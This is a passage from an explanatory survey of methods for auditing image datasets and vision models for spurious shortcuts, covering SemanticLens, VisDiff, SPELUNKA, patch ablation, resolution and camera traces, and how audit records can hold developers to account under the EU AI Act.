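Choi and Lim criticise LaViSE's analysis for needing someone to specify the groups and for treating every unrelated concept as a bias. ConceptScope avoids this by using CLIP to decide which concepts are essential, but CLIP has biases of its own. When Choi and Lim pasted the same 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds, CLIP rated the ocean versions closer to "albatross" (0.281 against 0.252). The alignment scores were still correct, with "seabird" scoring at least 1.05 on both backgrounds and neither "ocean" nor "forest" scoring above 0.88. The categories were also largely consistent across three CLIP models trained on different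 data.

That is more reassuring for backgrounds, which are easy to separate from a bird, than for properties that belong to the subject. If CLIP associated "bridegroom" mainly with dark suits, the software could classify the suit as a target concept and would then never report it as a bias. An auditor should therefore also check whether each target concept belongs to the class. The coarse masks, on a 16 by 16 grid, add some error for small objects.

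### Comparing captions

Captions make it possible to compare two image collections without training a classifier or an autoencoder. VisDiff (Dunlap et al., 2024) uses a language model to generate candidate differences from captions of both sets. CLIP then scores how well each candidate separates the two sets. The output can be a phrase such as "people posing beside a vehicle", which would be hard to convey in a single filter label.

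However, the language model can suggest only what the captions mention. Choi and Lim found that captions use different words for the same thing and are often too general, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. A captioner may also leave out the lawn under a golf ball because it isn't the subject of the picture, which would hide the kind of background detail an auditor is looking for. Caption comparison seems most useful for quickly identifying possible biases, which can then be measured with named features or human labels.

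### Telling whole datasets apart

Torralba and Efros proposed a more general test of dataset bias, a game called "Name That Dataset" in which the player guesses which dataset an image came from. If the datasets were all fair samples of the visual world, nobody could guess better than chance. They trained a simple classifier on images from 12 datasets, and it did far better than chance.

Liu and He repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using a modern network and three large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its accuracy stayed high when Liu and He changed the colours or added noise, which they took as a sign that it had learned something about content. But 20 human experts were right only 45.4% of the time, and a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

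Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, explain this puzzle by image resolution. The three collections contain images of different original sizes. Software shrinks or enlarges every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training, and this leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. They trained three networks of different designs, which reached 84–87%, and then ran several experiments:

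- They fed the networks meaningless computer-generated textures. At 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a common size in CC, they assigned 49–57% to CC.
- They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 by 224. Accuracy fell to 68–72%.
- They shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences reached 88–89%, more than with the real images.

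The textures isolate the effect of resolution best, because they have no content. They show that resolution alone can determine the network's answer, but not how much it contributes for a real photograph. The other two experiments don't completely separate resolution from content, because shrinking an image also destroys fine detail, and the difference images still contain the outlines of objects. Even so, accuracy in this game clearly can't measure how much the content of two collections differs.

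Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three clusters using DINOv2 features, without using the dataset names. They then matched the clusters to datasets in the way that gave the highest accuracy, which was 46.95%. The same procedure grouped images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of ten kinds of object, by category with 82% accuracy, so it can find groups that differ clearly in content.

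They describe 46.95% as close to chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the bias, but the figure is almost 14 points above chance. A more serious problem is that clustering can miss differences that are present in the features. In one of their own tests, they sharpened the DataComp images with an upscaling program and checked whether DINOv2's features could separate the sharpened versions from the originals. A linear classifier was right 77% of the time, while clustering was right 50% of the time, exactly chance. Clustering missed the difference because the images vary much more in other ways.

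Clustering finds the differences that dominate a collection and ignores smaller ones. This is desirable when the smaller difference is a resizing trace, but clustering would also ignore a watermark on a tenth of one collection's images, or a tendency to photograph sheep on grass. A model can learn either as a shortcut, so a low clustering score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

The remaining separation seemed to come from content. Correctly clustered images mostly showed people, interiors and clothing in CC, products and graphics in DataComp, and outdoor scenes in YFCC. CLIP assigned 84–86% of these images to the expected theme, though the researchers had written the themes after looking at images from the same clusters.

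### Traces of the camera

Besides resolution, a network can detect traces of the camera and of image processing without the auditor noticing. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear classifier can use an encoder's features to predict an image's JPEG compression and resizing, and even the make of the camera and its aperture, well above chance.

One proposed explanation for why encoders learn traces of camera settings is that these traces correlate with content. In a large web collection, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of weddings and eyewear differ in aperture. A network trained to predict content can use the traces to predict it slightly more accurately.

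To test the explanation, Stojnić and colleagues created the association themselves by assigning one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every training image, using the class's setting with some probability and a random setting otherwise. The higher this probability, the more the trained networks relied on compression. When the association was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same association, so the problem would not have been visible on a test set collected in the same way as the training set. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated.

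In a dataset audit, a filter may separate two groups because of how people took the pictures. If photographers shot men mostly at sports events with long lenses, a filter could respond to the blurred backgrounds, and LaViSE might still name it "baseball" because the top images show baseball. Before running any network, comparing file sizes, resolutions, compression settings and camera data between the groups is more useful than converting all images to one size and format, since traces of the earlier processing remain after conversion. If these properties differ, the auditor can compare filter responses again on a subset matched for them and see which gaps between the groups remain.

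### From the dataset to the model

Even an accurate audit of the training images does not show what a model learned from them. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018) tested how closely the training images are connected to what a model learns. For several pairs of attributes, such as heavy makeup and a pointy nose, they removed some of the training images in which only one of the two was present. The more of these images they removed, the more strongly the attributes were correlated in the remaining data. They trained 70 networks on such datasets, measured whether each network used the same internal patterns for both attributes, and compared the results with what people would expect.

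More bias in the data usually meant more bias in the network, but not in proportion. For "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose", a small imbalance in the data had a huge effect. For "male" and "oval face", imbalance had little effect, apparently because the right patterns were easy to learn.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which combinations of attributes a network would get wrong. One method used only the labels and picked combinations that were rare in the training data, while the other used the network's internal patterns. On face photographs, accuracy fell by 14 points for the top five combinations predicted from the labels and by 34 points for the top five predicted from the network. On scene photographs, the drops for the top 40 combinations were much closer, at 27 points for the labels and 30 for the network. The networks were AlexNets, so the exact figures may not apply to current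 models.

Training choices also affect how sensitive a network is to processing and camera traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet with extra blurring, colour changes and conversion to greyscale, and it was far less sensitive to these traces than the same design trained without those augmentations. Because both networks were trained on the same images, an audit of the dataset would not have revealed this difference.

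The finding that 75% of leatherback turtles are pictured on beaches is therefore a reason to test whether a model relies on sand. Choi and Lim ran a rough version of this test. They divided ImageNet's test images by whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, and measured the accuracy of 34 models on each group. Accuracy tended to be lower when the bias concept was weak, even among images with a strong target concept. This suggests that the models use the context, but a turtle under water may also be harder to see. Replacing the sand with water in the same photograph would separate the two explanations.

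An audit that finds no bias in a dataset is weak evidence that a model trained on it is unbiased. The developer may have started from a network pretrained on another dataset, and the model can inherit associations from that network that are absent from the audited images.

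## Finding and repairing shortcuts in a trained model

To repair a shortcut, a developer first has to find the units behind it. Dreyer and colleagues looked for such units in two audits using SemanticLens, which maps each unit into the embedding space that CLIP uses for both images and text. The first audit examined how a ResNet-50 recognises oxen, and the second examined and repaired a skin-cancer classifier. The figures here come from the January 2025 preprint. Fraunhofer HHI, the researchers' institute, has since announced the work's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

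### Scoring units against two lists

For the ox audit, Dreyer and colleagues wrote a list of 16 valid concepts, such as "curved horns", "hooves" and "wide muzzle", and a list of 19 spurious ones, such as "cart", "savanna" and "palm tree". The software then gives each unit k two alignment scores:

a_valid(k) = max [cos(ϑ_v, ϑ_k) − cos(ϑ_0, ϑ_k)], over all valid concepts v

a_spur(k) = max [cos(ϑ_s, ϑ_k) − cos(ϑ_0, ϑ_k)], over all spurious concepts s.

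The brackets hold the same match score that SemanticLens uses for searching, with ϑ_0 for the empty prompt. Suppose four units have these similarities:

| Empty prompt | Best valid concept | Best spurious concept | a_valid | a_spur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | curved horns, 0.24 | wooden, 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| 0.16 | legs, 0.14 | cart, 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | long fur, 0.22 | grassland, 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
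| 0.20 | gray skin, 0.17 | mud, 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

The first unit is what an auditor hopes to find, and the second may encode a shortcut. The third matches both lists, as the real "long fur" filter might, so a high valid score does not rule out a shortcut. The fourth matches neither list, so someone has to look at its images.

Each score is a maximum, so adding phrases to a list can raise the score but never lower it. An auditor who writes 100 spurious phrases and ten valid ones will find more spurious units for that reason alone. A third list of irrelevant phrases, such as "teapot", would show how high the scores get by chance.

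Dreyer and colleagues excluded units that the model hardly uses for "ox" by computing each unit's relevance on the test images and dropping those that never reached 2.8% of the total. The highest relevance of any single unit was 60.8% in the ResNet-50 and 8.0% in a VGG-16, a close relative of VGG19. These percentages refer to each unit's maximum across the test images, so a unit may have been kept because of one unusual photograph.

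The units relevant to "ox" included several for horns and fur, but also units for carts, palm trees and an Indian person. The last two had been unlabelled earlier, and Dreyer and colleagues had since added their concepts to the spurious list. They found that the palm tree unit is also highly relevant to "thatch", "bell cote" and "swimming trunks", and the unit for an Indian person to "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw". Removing either unit to repair "ox" would therefore affect those classes too.

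### Testing the suspects together

Dreyer and colleagues then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw the spurious concepts without an ox, and measured how well the "ox" score separated these pictures from real photographs of oxen. When the pictures contained only one concept, the AUC was above 0.98, meaning that the real ox scored higher in more than 98% of pairs. The AUC fell to 0.91 for pictures that combined the person, the cart and the palm trees, and over half of these pictures had "ox" among their top five classes.

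The AUC and the top-five result measure different things, which is why the AUC can look much less alarming. A real ox usually gets a higher "ox" score than the generated scene does. But more than half the time, "ox" is among the scene's five highest-scoring classes out of 1,000. Neither figure means that "ox" was the model's first answer.

An auditor who tested the concepts one at a time would have found almost nothing. But testing every combination takes a lot of work, since 19 concepts can form 969 groups of three. The relevance scores help the auditor decide which groups to test first.

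The best evidence that the unit names were informative comes from the VGG-16, which had no relevant unit for palm trees. When the person pulled the cart through a savanna, the AUC was below 0.9 for both networks. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet-50 responded much more strongly than the VGG-16, as expected from the alignment scores. If the generator had added something ox-like to the pictures, both networks should have responded.

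Dreyer and colleagues repeated the scoring for 26 more ImageNet classes, using only valid concepts. Every class had at least one relevant unit that did not match the list. For example, the model used a unit for snow to recognise shovels, one for a child to recognise screwdrivers, and one for a Black person to recognise steel drums. They suggest that units like the last one may point to a fairness problem.

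This standard is strict because a class fails if even one relevant unit is outside its list. The lists are also uneven. The list for "beer glass" includes "cold glass touch", which a photograph cannot show. "Running through snow" counts as valid for a red fox and "open water view" for a pier, although both describe backgrounds. The individual cases are therefore more informative than the count of 26 out of 26. For example, a child would probably not count as valid evidence for a screwdriver on any reasonable list.

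### The melanoma audit

The second audit examined a VGG-16 that sorts magnified photographs of skin lesions into "melanoma" and "other". Dermatologists' rule of thumb for melanoma is ABCDE, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues turned it into phrases such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border", "blue-white veil", "large lesion" and "crusty surface". They used "crusty surface" in place of "evolving" because one photograph can't show a lesion changing over time. They also listed spurious features that earlier studies had reported as problems, including hairs, plasters, rulers, red skin and pen marks.

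The penultimate layer has 512 units, including one for measurement scales, one for blue plasters and one for red skin. The classifier relied strongly on plasters and red skin for "other", and slightly more on measurement scales for "melanoma" than for "other". The danger is that it could miss a melanoma on red skin or beside a plaster. Ordinary test accuracy could not reveal this mistake because the test set contained no such melanomas.

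The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they pruned 40 of the 512 units and changed nothing else. In the other, they deleted the training images that contained the artefacts and retrained the network, pasting hand-made artefacts onto randomly chosen pictures so that a plaster no longer predicted the answer.

Both repairs raised accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanoma. The preprint gives a single pair of melanoma figures for the two methods, 71.4% before and 72.8% after. This gain is small, since if 500 of the 2,533 test images were melanomas without artefacts, 1.4 points would be seven images.

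To test the repairs, Dreyer and colleagues added artefacts to clean test images. They pasted in rulers and plasters cut from real photographs and imitated red skin with a tint. The pruned model remained highly sensitive, and redness still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma lesions by over 20%. Only the retrained model became much less sensitive to all three.

This drop is unexpected because red skin had counted towards "other", the correct label for these pictures, so added redness should have made "other" more likely. The tint replaced 30% of every pixel with a pinkish red, in the lesion as well as on the skin around it. A dark brown pixel with RGB values of (80, 50, 40), for example, becomes (125, 73, 73), which is lighter and redder. The drop may have come from the classifier reacting to the changed lesion, in which case pruning the unit for red skin could not have helped. Tinting only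 the surrounding skin would show whether the change to the lesion was responsible.

### Why pruning may fail

The preprint does not explain why pruning did so little, but there are several likely reasons besides the tint.

Pruning removes only the units that someone has labelled, and other units may carry the same information. Suppose redness adds 2.0 to the score for "other" through the 40 pruned units and only 0.005 through each of the remaining 472. No one would label any of those 472 units "red skin", but together they add 2.36, more than the pruned units did.

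Similar names are also an unreliable guide to what to remove. Dreyer and colleagues point out that CLIP may represent a zebra's stripes and a striped fish's stripes similarly, while the classifier uses them quite differently. Conversely, a unit labelled "irregular border" might respond to the edge of a plaster.

Pruning in the penultimate layer also leaves every earlier layer unchanged, so those layers still detect redness and pass it on to the remaining units. Retraining can change all of these layers, and the training loss favours such changes because the artefacts no longer help classify the new training images.

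Retraining had one advantage in the comparison, because the network had trained on artefacts much like those in the test. Memorisation alone does not explain the result, since the training artefacts were hand-made and the test's rulers and plasters came from real photographs. However, the comparison does not show how the model would handle a kind of artefact missing from its training images.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

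The melanoma audit started from a list of known problems. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, studied the case where no such list exists. They planted artificial signals in image datasets and trained models that demonstrably relied on those signals. They applied three kinds of explanation to the models: heatmaps, concept tests such as TCAV, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

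The explanations were unreliable when the user did not know which signal to look for, especially for signals that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes made it look as if a model relied on a planted signal when it did not, so an auditor could both miss a real shortcut and report a false one.

SemanticLens partly addresses this by setting aside relevant units that match no word, which is how the palm trees were found. But someone still has to recognise what such a unit's images have in common. This is easy with palm trees, but twenty pictures that share only a slight blur would probably look unrelated. Three newer methods are designed to find shortcuts without a list of suspected ones.

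### Learning from the model's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from the images a classifier gets wrong. The auditor needs the model's weights and a set of images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or other possible shortcuts. For each class, the software does the following:

1. It cuts the pictures that the model assigned to the class into patches and breaks their activations down into a few non-negative directions, which serve as concepts.
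2. It collects the false negatives, which are pictures of the class that the model missed, and the false positives, which it wrongly assigned to the class.
3. For each of these pictures, it uses the gradient to shift the activations towards the right answer. The model's weights stay the same.
4. It records which concepts appear or disappear as a result.

The bias score of a concept is

S = ½ · [(share of false negatives with the concept after the shift − share before) + (share of false positives with the concept before the shift − share after)].

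When a model mistakes a waterbird in a forest for a landbird, the bird already has a waterbird's beak and feet. If the model relies on backgrounds, the easiest way to correct this mistake is to add water, and the easiest way to correct the opposite mistake is to remove it.

| Concept | Missed waterbirds, before and after | Landbirds taken for waterbirds, before and after | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 10%, 80% | 90%, 20% | 0.70 |
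| Webbed feet | 80%, 90% | 20%, 10% | 0.10 |

In this invented example, only "open water" passes the cutoff of 0.55, which Vitry and colleagues chose after comparing scores with the known backgrounds. To repair the model, they subtract the flagged directions from its activations each time it classifies a picture, then rescale the activations to their original length.

They measured the effect by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut where the model does worst, such as waterbirds on land. In Coloured MNIST, the third dataset, each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. The figures below for this dataset come from audit images with the same colour bias as the training set.

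| Dataset | Original model | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, blond or not | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is convincing because removing the same number of random concepts did not help. The comparison is weaker on CelebA because the random control varied so much between runs (±17.9 points). The repair made things worse on Coloured MNIST. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape share directions in this network, so removing one damages the other.

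Removing concepts also achieves much lower worst-group accuracy than retraining. Vitry and colleagues quote three retraining methods that reach 87–93% on Waterbirds and 81–89% on CelebA, although all three require labels for the shortcut and the Waterbirds figures come from a larger network.

The repair improved the model on CelebA, but it is unclear what was removed, and an auditor would struggle to say in words what had been wrong. The known shortcut is gender, because few of the blond people in the training photographs are men. None of the flagged concepts correlated strongly with gender. One, flagged as a bias for "blond", showed long blond hair, where the color is valid evidence and the length is a clue to gender.

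The method also needs test images on which the shortcut causes mistakes. Suppose someone had applied it to the skin-cancer classifier, in which plasters count towards "other". No melanoma in the test set has a plaster, so there is no plaster to remove from the melanomas that the model misclassified as "other". If the plaster concept is active only where there is a plaster, the second half of the score is at best zero and S cannot exceed 0.5, so the most dangerous shortcut in that model would fall below the cutoff. Vitry and colleagues recommend targeted test images when errors are scarce, but choosing them requires some idea of what might be wrong.

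### Comparing captions of the top results

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models used for image search. An image search has no right answers, so the method can't start from the model's mistakes. The software captions every picture in a collection, extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and compares how often each one occurs in the top results for a query with how often it occurs in the whole collection.

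In a search of a collection of faces for "person", one model, AIMv2, over-represented Asian women by 19 percentage points and smiling people by 12. A search for "good" also favoured smiling faces.

The captions may be biased themselves. Let α be the share of pictures containing a tie whose caption mentions it, and β the share without a tie whose caption mentions one anyway. The expected result is

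observed difference = (α − β) · true difference.

If α is 0.60 and β is 0.05, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 11 points. The measured difference is too small, but its direction is correct as long as α is larger than β.

This holds only if the captioning model is equally accurate on the top results and on the rest. Suppose 20% of the pictures in both groups contain a tie, but the top results are clearer portraits. If the captions mention 80% of the ties in the top results and 50% in the collection as a whole, ties will appear in 16% and 10% of the captions. The researchers report differences above five points, so they would report this six-point difference even though the pictures don't differ. They got similar results with three captioning models, which is reassuring unless all three miss more ties in the less clear pictures.

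Of the 15 associations that could be checked on a second collection of faces, 14 went in the same direction, though some were much weaker. Several of the 15 concern the same description in different models, so the checks are not all independent.

Parent and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions predict which images rank in the top 5% for a query. With 16 descriptions per query, the average AUC was 0.93 across four datasets. For jewellery it was also 0.93, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative method, but it fell to 0.56, close to guessing, with only two descriptions. The predictor used similarities between images and texts, as the search itself does, so 16 unrelated words might also predict the ranking fairly well, and it would be useful to test this.

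The method removes the need for a list of suspected shortcuts, but, like VisDiff, it finds only what captions mention. It recovered a greyscale cue that the researchers had planted, but a caption is more likely to mention that a photograph is black and white than that its background is slightly blurred. Parent and colleagues also leave it to people to decide whether an association is harmful.

### Removing one patch at a time

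Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, replace the list of suspects with a box around the object. A common vision transformer divides a picture into 196 patches and can run with some of them missing. The software leaves out one patch at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the right class falls. Because it does not paint over the patch, the model cannot react to a grey square. The software then computes two ratios:

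M-TSI = largest drop for a patch outside the box / largest drop for a patch inside

A-TSI = average drop outside / average drop inside.

Suppose the box covers 40 patches, with an average drop of 0.02 and a largest drop of 0.05. Outside the box, one patch contains a watermark and has a drop of 0.20, while the other 155 have none. M-TSI is 4, which exposes the watermark. A-TSI is only 0.06 because it averages the watermark's drop over all 156 patches outside the box.

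On ImageNet, the method found photographs in which watermarks mattered more than the object. It also gave different results for three transformers with the same design. For images that all three classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for a model trained on labels, 0.68 for MAE, which was first trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, and 0.35 for DINO, which was first trained on unlabelled images in another way. The training method therefore seems to affect how much a model relies on surroundings.

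A high ratio does not always indicate a shortcut. The classes with the highest values included "space bar", "ping-pong ball" and "puck". A ping-pong ball may fill a single patch, and a photograph of a space bar looks much like one of a typewriter keyboard. Kang and colleagues also found boxes that were wrong or incomplete. They left out 11,221 images, over a fifth of the set, because the box covered nearly the whole image.

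The method can also miss shortcuts. It cannot detect one inside the box, such as the colour of a lesion. It may miss one that spans several patches, because removing a single patch leaves the rest in place, and ablating one of several duplicate units has the same problem. A watermark that covers five patches may still be readable after one is removed, and a blur across the whole background would hardly change.

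All three methods can therefore find some unsuspected shortcuts, provided the shortcut causes errors, appears in captions or sits in a few patches outside the object. They could all miss a faint signal spread across the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues' design would be a good way to test this. Someone plants a signal, trains a model that relies on it, and gives the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the signal is.

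### Shortcuts from pretraining

Many developers add a small classifier to an encoder that someone else trained on a huge image collection, instead of training a network from scratch. In *The Clever Hans effect in unsupervised learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) found that shortcuts were widespread in popular encoders trained without labels. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.) In examples from medicine and industrial inspection, classifiers built on these encoders lost accuracy when the data changed.

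An encoder can learn a shortcut during pretraining, before anyone has chosen a classification task. For example, an encoder trained to recognise when two crops come from the same photograph can rely on a watermark visible in both. A developer who later builds a classifier on that encoder would miss the shortcut if they audited only their own images.

This also limits the repair. If the developer keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the last layer, the new weights can exclude a feature for watermarks but cannot split a feature that mixes watermarks with something useful. The encoder often does have the useful features. Of the three retraining methods that Vitry and colleagues quote, a method that changes only the last layer has the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 92.9%. However, its encoder had already been trained on the task, so a general-purpose encoder without that training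 might not do as well.

### Signs of a failed repair

The clearest sign that a shortcut remains is that adding the artefact still changes the model's answers. The pruned skin-cancer classifier was more accurate on clean images and would have passed an ordinary test. Developers should test the model with the artefact added to pictures of every class, especially melanomas if the model treats the artefact as evidence for "other".

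If removing randomly chosen units helps as much as the repair does, the improvement may have little to do with the shortcut. Repeating both the repair and the random removal with different random seeds shows whether the difference between them is stable.

Average accuracy can rise while the worst group stays the same or gets worse, for example if a model improves on waterbirds at sea but declines on the few on land. Accuracy on other classes may also fall, especially if the model used the same units to recognise them. In another experiment, Vitry and colleagues removed flagged concepts from a network that had learned digits without any colour bias. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88% to between 76% and 82%, so some of those concepts were evidently useful for recognising digits.

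After retraining, the shortcut may reappear in different units. The old unit numbers and labels no longer apply, so the auditor has to name the units and compute their relevance again. If a new unit for plasters is relevant to the class "other", the retraining did not fully remove the shortcut.

Finally, the repaired model may ignore only the specific artefacts used in its training. For example, its predictions may no longer be affected by the hand-made plasters it was trained on, but still change when a photograph shows a real plaster in another colour.

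## Using the findings to hold developers to account

A company might sell a classifier for spotting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and an auditor might report that it relies on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. If the auditor is right, the classifier works best on patients whose doctors have already found the problem, and a hospital would want to know that before using it to look for new cases. The company may answer that the auditor misread a few filters. To settle the dispute, someone who trusts neither side has to repeat the auditor's work.

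An auditor's findings can be used to hold developers to account only if the auditor recorded which version of the model they tested, on which images and with which thresholds, since all of these can change the result. A finding should also lead to a prediction that could turn out false. For example, if the auditor finds that a model's score depends on a drain in the picture, the score should fall when someone edits the drain out.

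Models that report concepts by design also need independent testing. A concept bottleneck model bases every prediction on a layer of named concepts. Mollapour and colleagues warn that the concept scores can still carry hidden information about the class, so a score called "air outside the lung" might partly encode the final answer. They treat even readable concept explanations as claims that need an independent test.

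Different people need different things from the audit. The company's engineers need the unit numbers and the training images behind them to repair the model. A second auditor needs enough access to rerun the tests. The hospital needs to know which patients the classifier is likely to miss, and has little use for unit numbers. A regulator has to connect the finding to a legal requirement and be sure that the tested model is the one on sale. A patient whose collapsed lung went unnoticed needs to know whether the software contributed, in terms they can use in a complaint.

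### An audit record

A record for the X-ray classifier might look like this. The figures, like the classifier, are imaginary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.3, a ResNet-50 with two classes; fingerprint of the weights file on record |
| Auditor and access | Hospital physicists, paid by the hospital; weights and training images, on the company's premises |
| Layer and units | Last block; the 118 of 2,048 filters that supplied at least 2% of the relevance for some collapsed lung |
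| Probe dataset | 20,000 X-rays from two hospitals that supplied no training images; half for naming, half for testing |
| Naming method | SemanticLens, with a vision-language model trained on X-rays and 400 terms from radiologists |
| Units left unnamed | 47 of 118 (40%), which supply 35% of the relevance |
| Test scores | Median correlation of 0.24 for the 71 names kept and 0.03 for shuffled names; 0.38 to 0.52 for three "chest drain" units |
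| Thresholds | A name had to beat one broader rival, one narrower rival and 95% of shuffled names; fixed before testing |
| Relevance measure | Concept relevance propagation; the drain units supply 22% of the relevance on X-rays with a drain |
| Test on the output | Of 200 collapsed lungs with a drain, the model flagged 184; with the drain edited out, 122; with an equal area edited elsewhere, 182 |
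| Training data | A drain appears in 72% of collapsed lungs and 3% of other X-rays |
| Accuracy by group | Flagged 651 of 700 collapsed lungs with a drain (93%) and 192 of 300 without (64%); false alarms 5% |
| Expert judgements | Two radiologists, working separately, accepted 64 of the 71 names; both rejected drains as grounds for the diagnosis |
| Repair | Version 2.4, retrained with 4,000 more untreated cases |
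| Retest, on new X-rays | Flagged 91% with a drain and 83% without; false alarms 5%; editing out the drain lowered the number flagged from 181 to 173 of 200 |
| Remaining doubts | The unnamed units; no X-rays from portable machines |

The company could truthfully advertise that version 2.3 finds 84% of collapsed lungs, since it flagged 843 of 1,000. But that overall figure doesn't show that the detection rate differs by 29 percentage points between treated and untreated patients.

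The test on the output is the hardest entry for the company to dispute, because its result holds even if every name in the record is wrong. Removing the drain made the model lose 62 of its 184 correct answers. It lost only two when another part of the picture was edited, so editing alone does not explain the drop. The names are still useful, because they suggested what to edit and show the engineers where to look.

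The 47 unnamed units account for 35% of the relevance, so another shortcut may well be among them. The record should also keep the seven names that the radiologists did not accept, along with their reasons, because dropping disputed names without saying so makes the others look more certain than they are.

Auditors need to fix thresholds before the test because, with 118 units and several scores, they can nearly always find a threshold that supports the conclusion they expected. The false alarm rate also matters, because a developer could raise the 64% by making the model flag more X-rays of every kind. Only an unchanged false alarm rate rules this out. In the retest, the model still depended on drains, but much less than before.

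Two older kinds of document overlap with such a record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed datasheets, which answer standard questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling and suitable uses. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed model cards, which are short documents on a model's intended use, limits and performance for different groups. The 72% and 3% figures belong in a datasheet, and the 93% and 64% figures in a model card. However, the developer usually writes both documents, and neither normally covers what the model relies on.

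### A procedure from factory inspection

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) sets out an audit procedure and tries it on classifiers that recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers. The procedure was used to audit heatmaps rather than named units, but most of the steps would work for either.

1. The auditor states what the explanation is for. Helping an operator find a defect and checking what the model relies on are different uses.
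2. The auditor measures the classifier's accuracy first, taking two steps of the procedure for this. About 85% of the labelled wafers had no defect, so Jia and colleagues gave each class equal weight. They also kept wafers from one manufacturing lot together, in either the training or the test set, because otherwise a model could score well by recognising the lot.
3. The auditor picks a heatmap method that suits the network. Grad-CAM suits networks that keep a spatial grid up to the last stage. For transformers that gather everything into one summary vector, Jia and colleagues recommend attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers.
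4. The auditor blanks out pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the class probability. The area under this curve, the deletion AUC, is low if the heatmap found pixels that mattered.
5. The auditor repeats the test with pixels in random order, with another way of filling the gaps, and with RISE, which hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and records how the output changes.
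6. If the heatmap fails one of these controls, the auditor looks for the cause.
7. The auditor decides what the explanation may be used for, and with which warnings.

The controls changed the conclusions considerably. These are deletion AUCs for three of the four networks, and lower is better:

| Network and heatmap | Pixels blanked | Random order | RISE | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
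| ResNet-18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Grad-CAM did no better than chance on either convolutional network. For the ResNet-18, it put nearly the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect. These maps could still look plausible when overlaid on the wafer. Attention rollout was clearly better than chance when the software blanked the pixels, but not when it blurred them. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small defect leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise.

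The results changed again on photographs of manufactured objects. RISE had been the best method for every network on the wafers, but here Grad-CAM beat it on all three networks that used Grad-CAM. Attention rollout matched the real defects best on these photographs but had the worst deletion score of the standard heatmaps. An inspector would have been reassured to see it highlight the defect, even though the highlighted pixels were a poor guide to what the classifier used.

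An audit record should therefore state how the auditor altered the pictures, along with the resulting score and the numbers behind it. In their abstract, Jia and colleagues report that ViT-Tiny differs from all three other networks by more than 1.1 standard deviations. For one of the three, Swin-Tiny, the means are 0.432 and 0.211 and both standard deviations are 0.233, so the difference is 0.95 standard deviations, which is also the figure in the results section. The error hardly affects the argument, but readers can catch it only because Jia and colleagues published the means. They also disclosed that they had replaced one failed training run, which is good practice.

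For the X-ray classifier, shuffled names would replace the random pixel order, and a second way of editing out the drain would replace blurring.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The "provider" is roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

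The wafer classifiers would probably fall outside this group. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, states that a system used only for quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function. Chip makers could then choose whether to follow Jia and colleagues' procedure.

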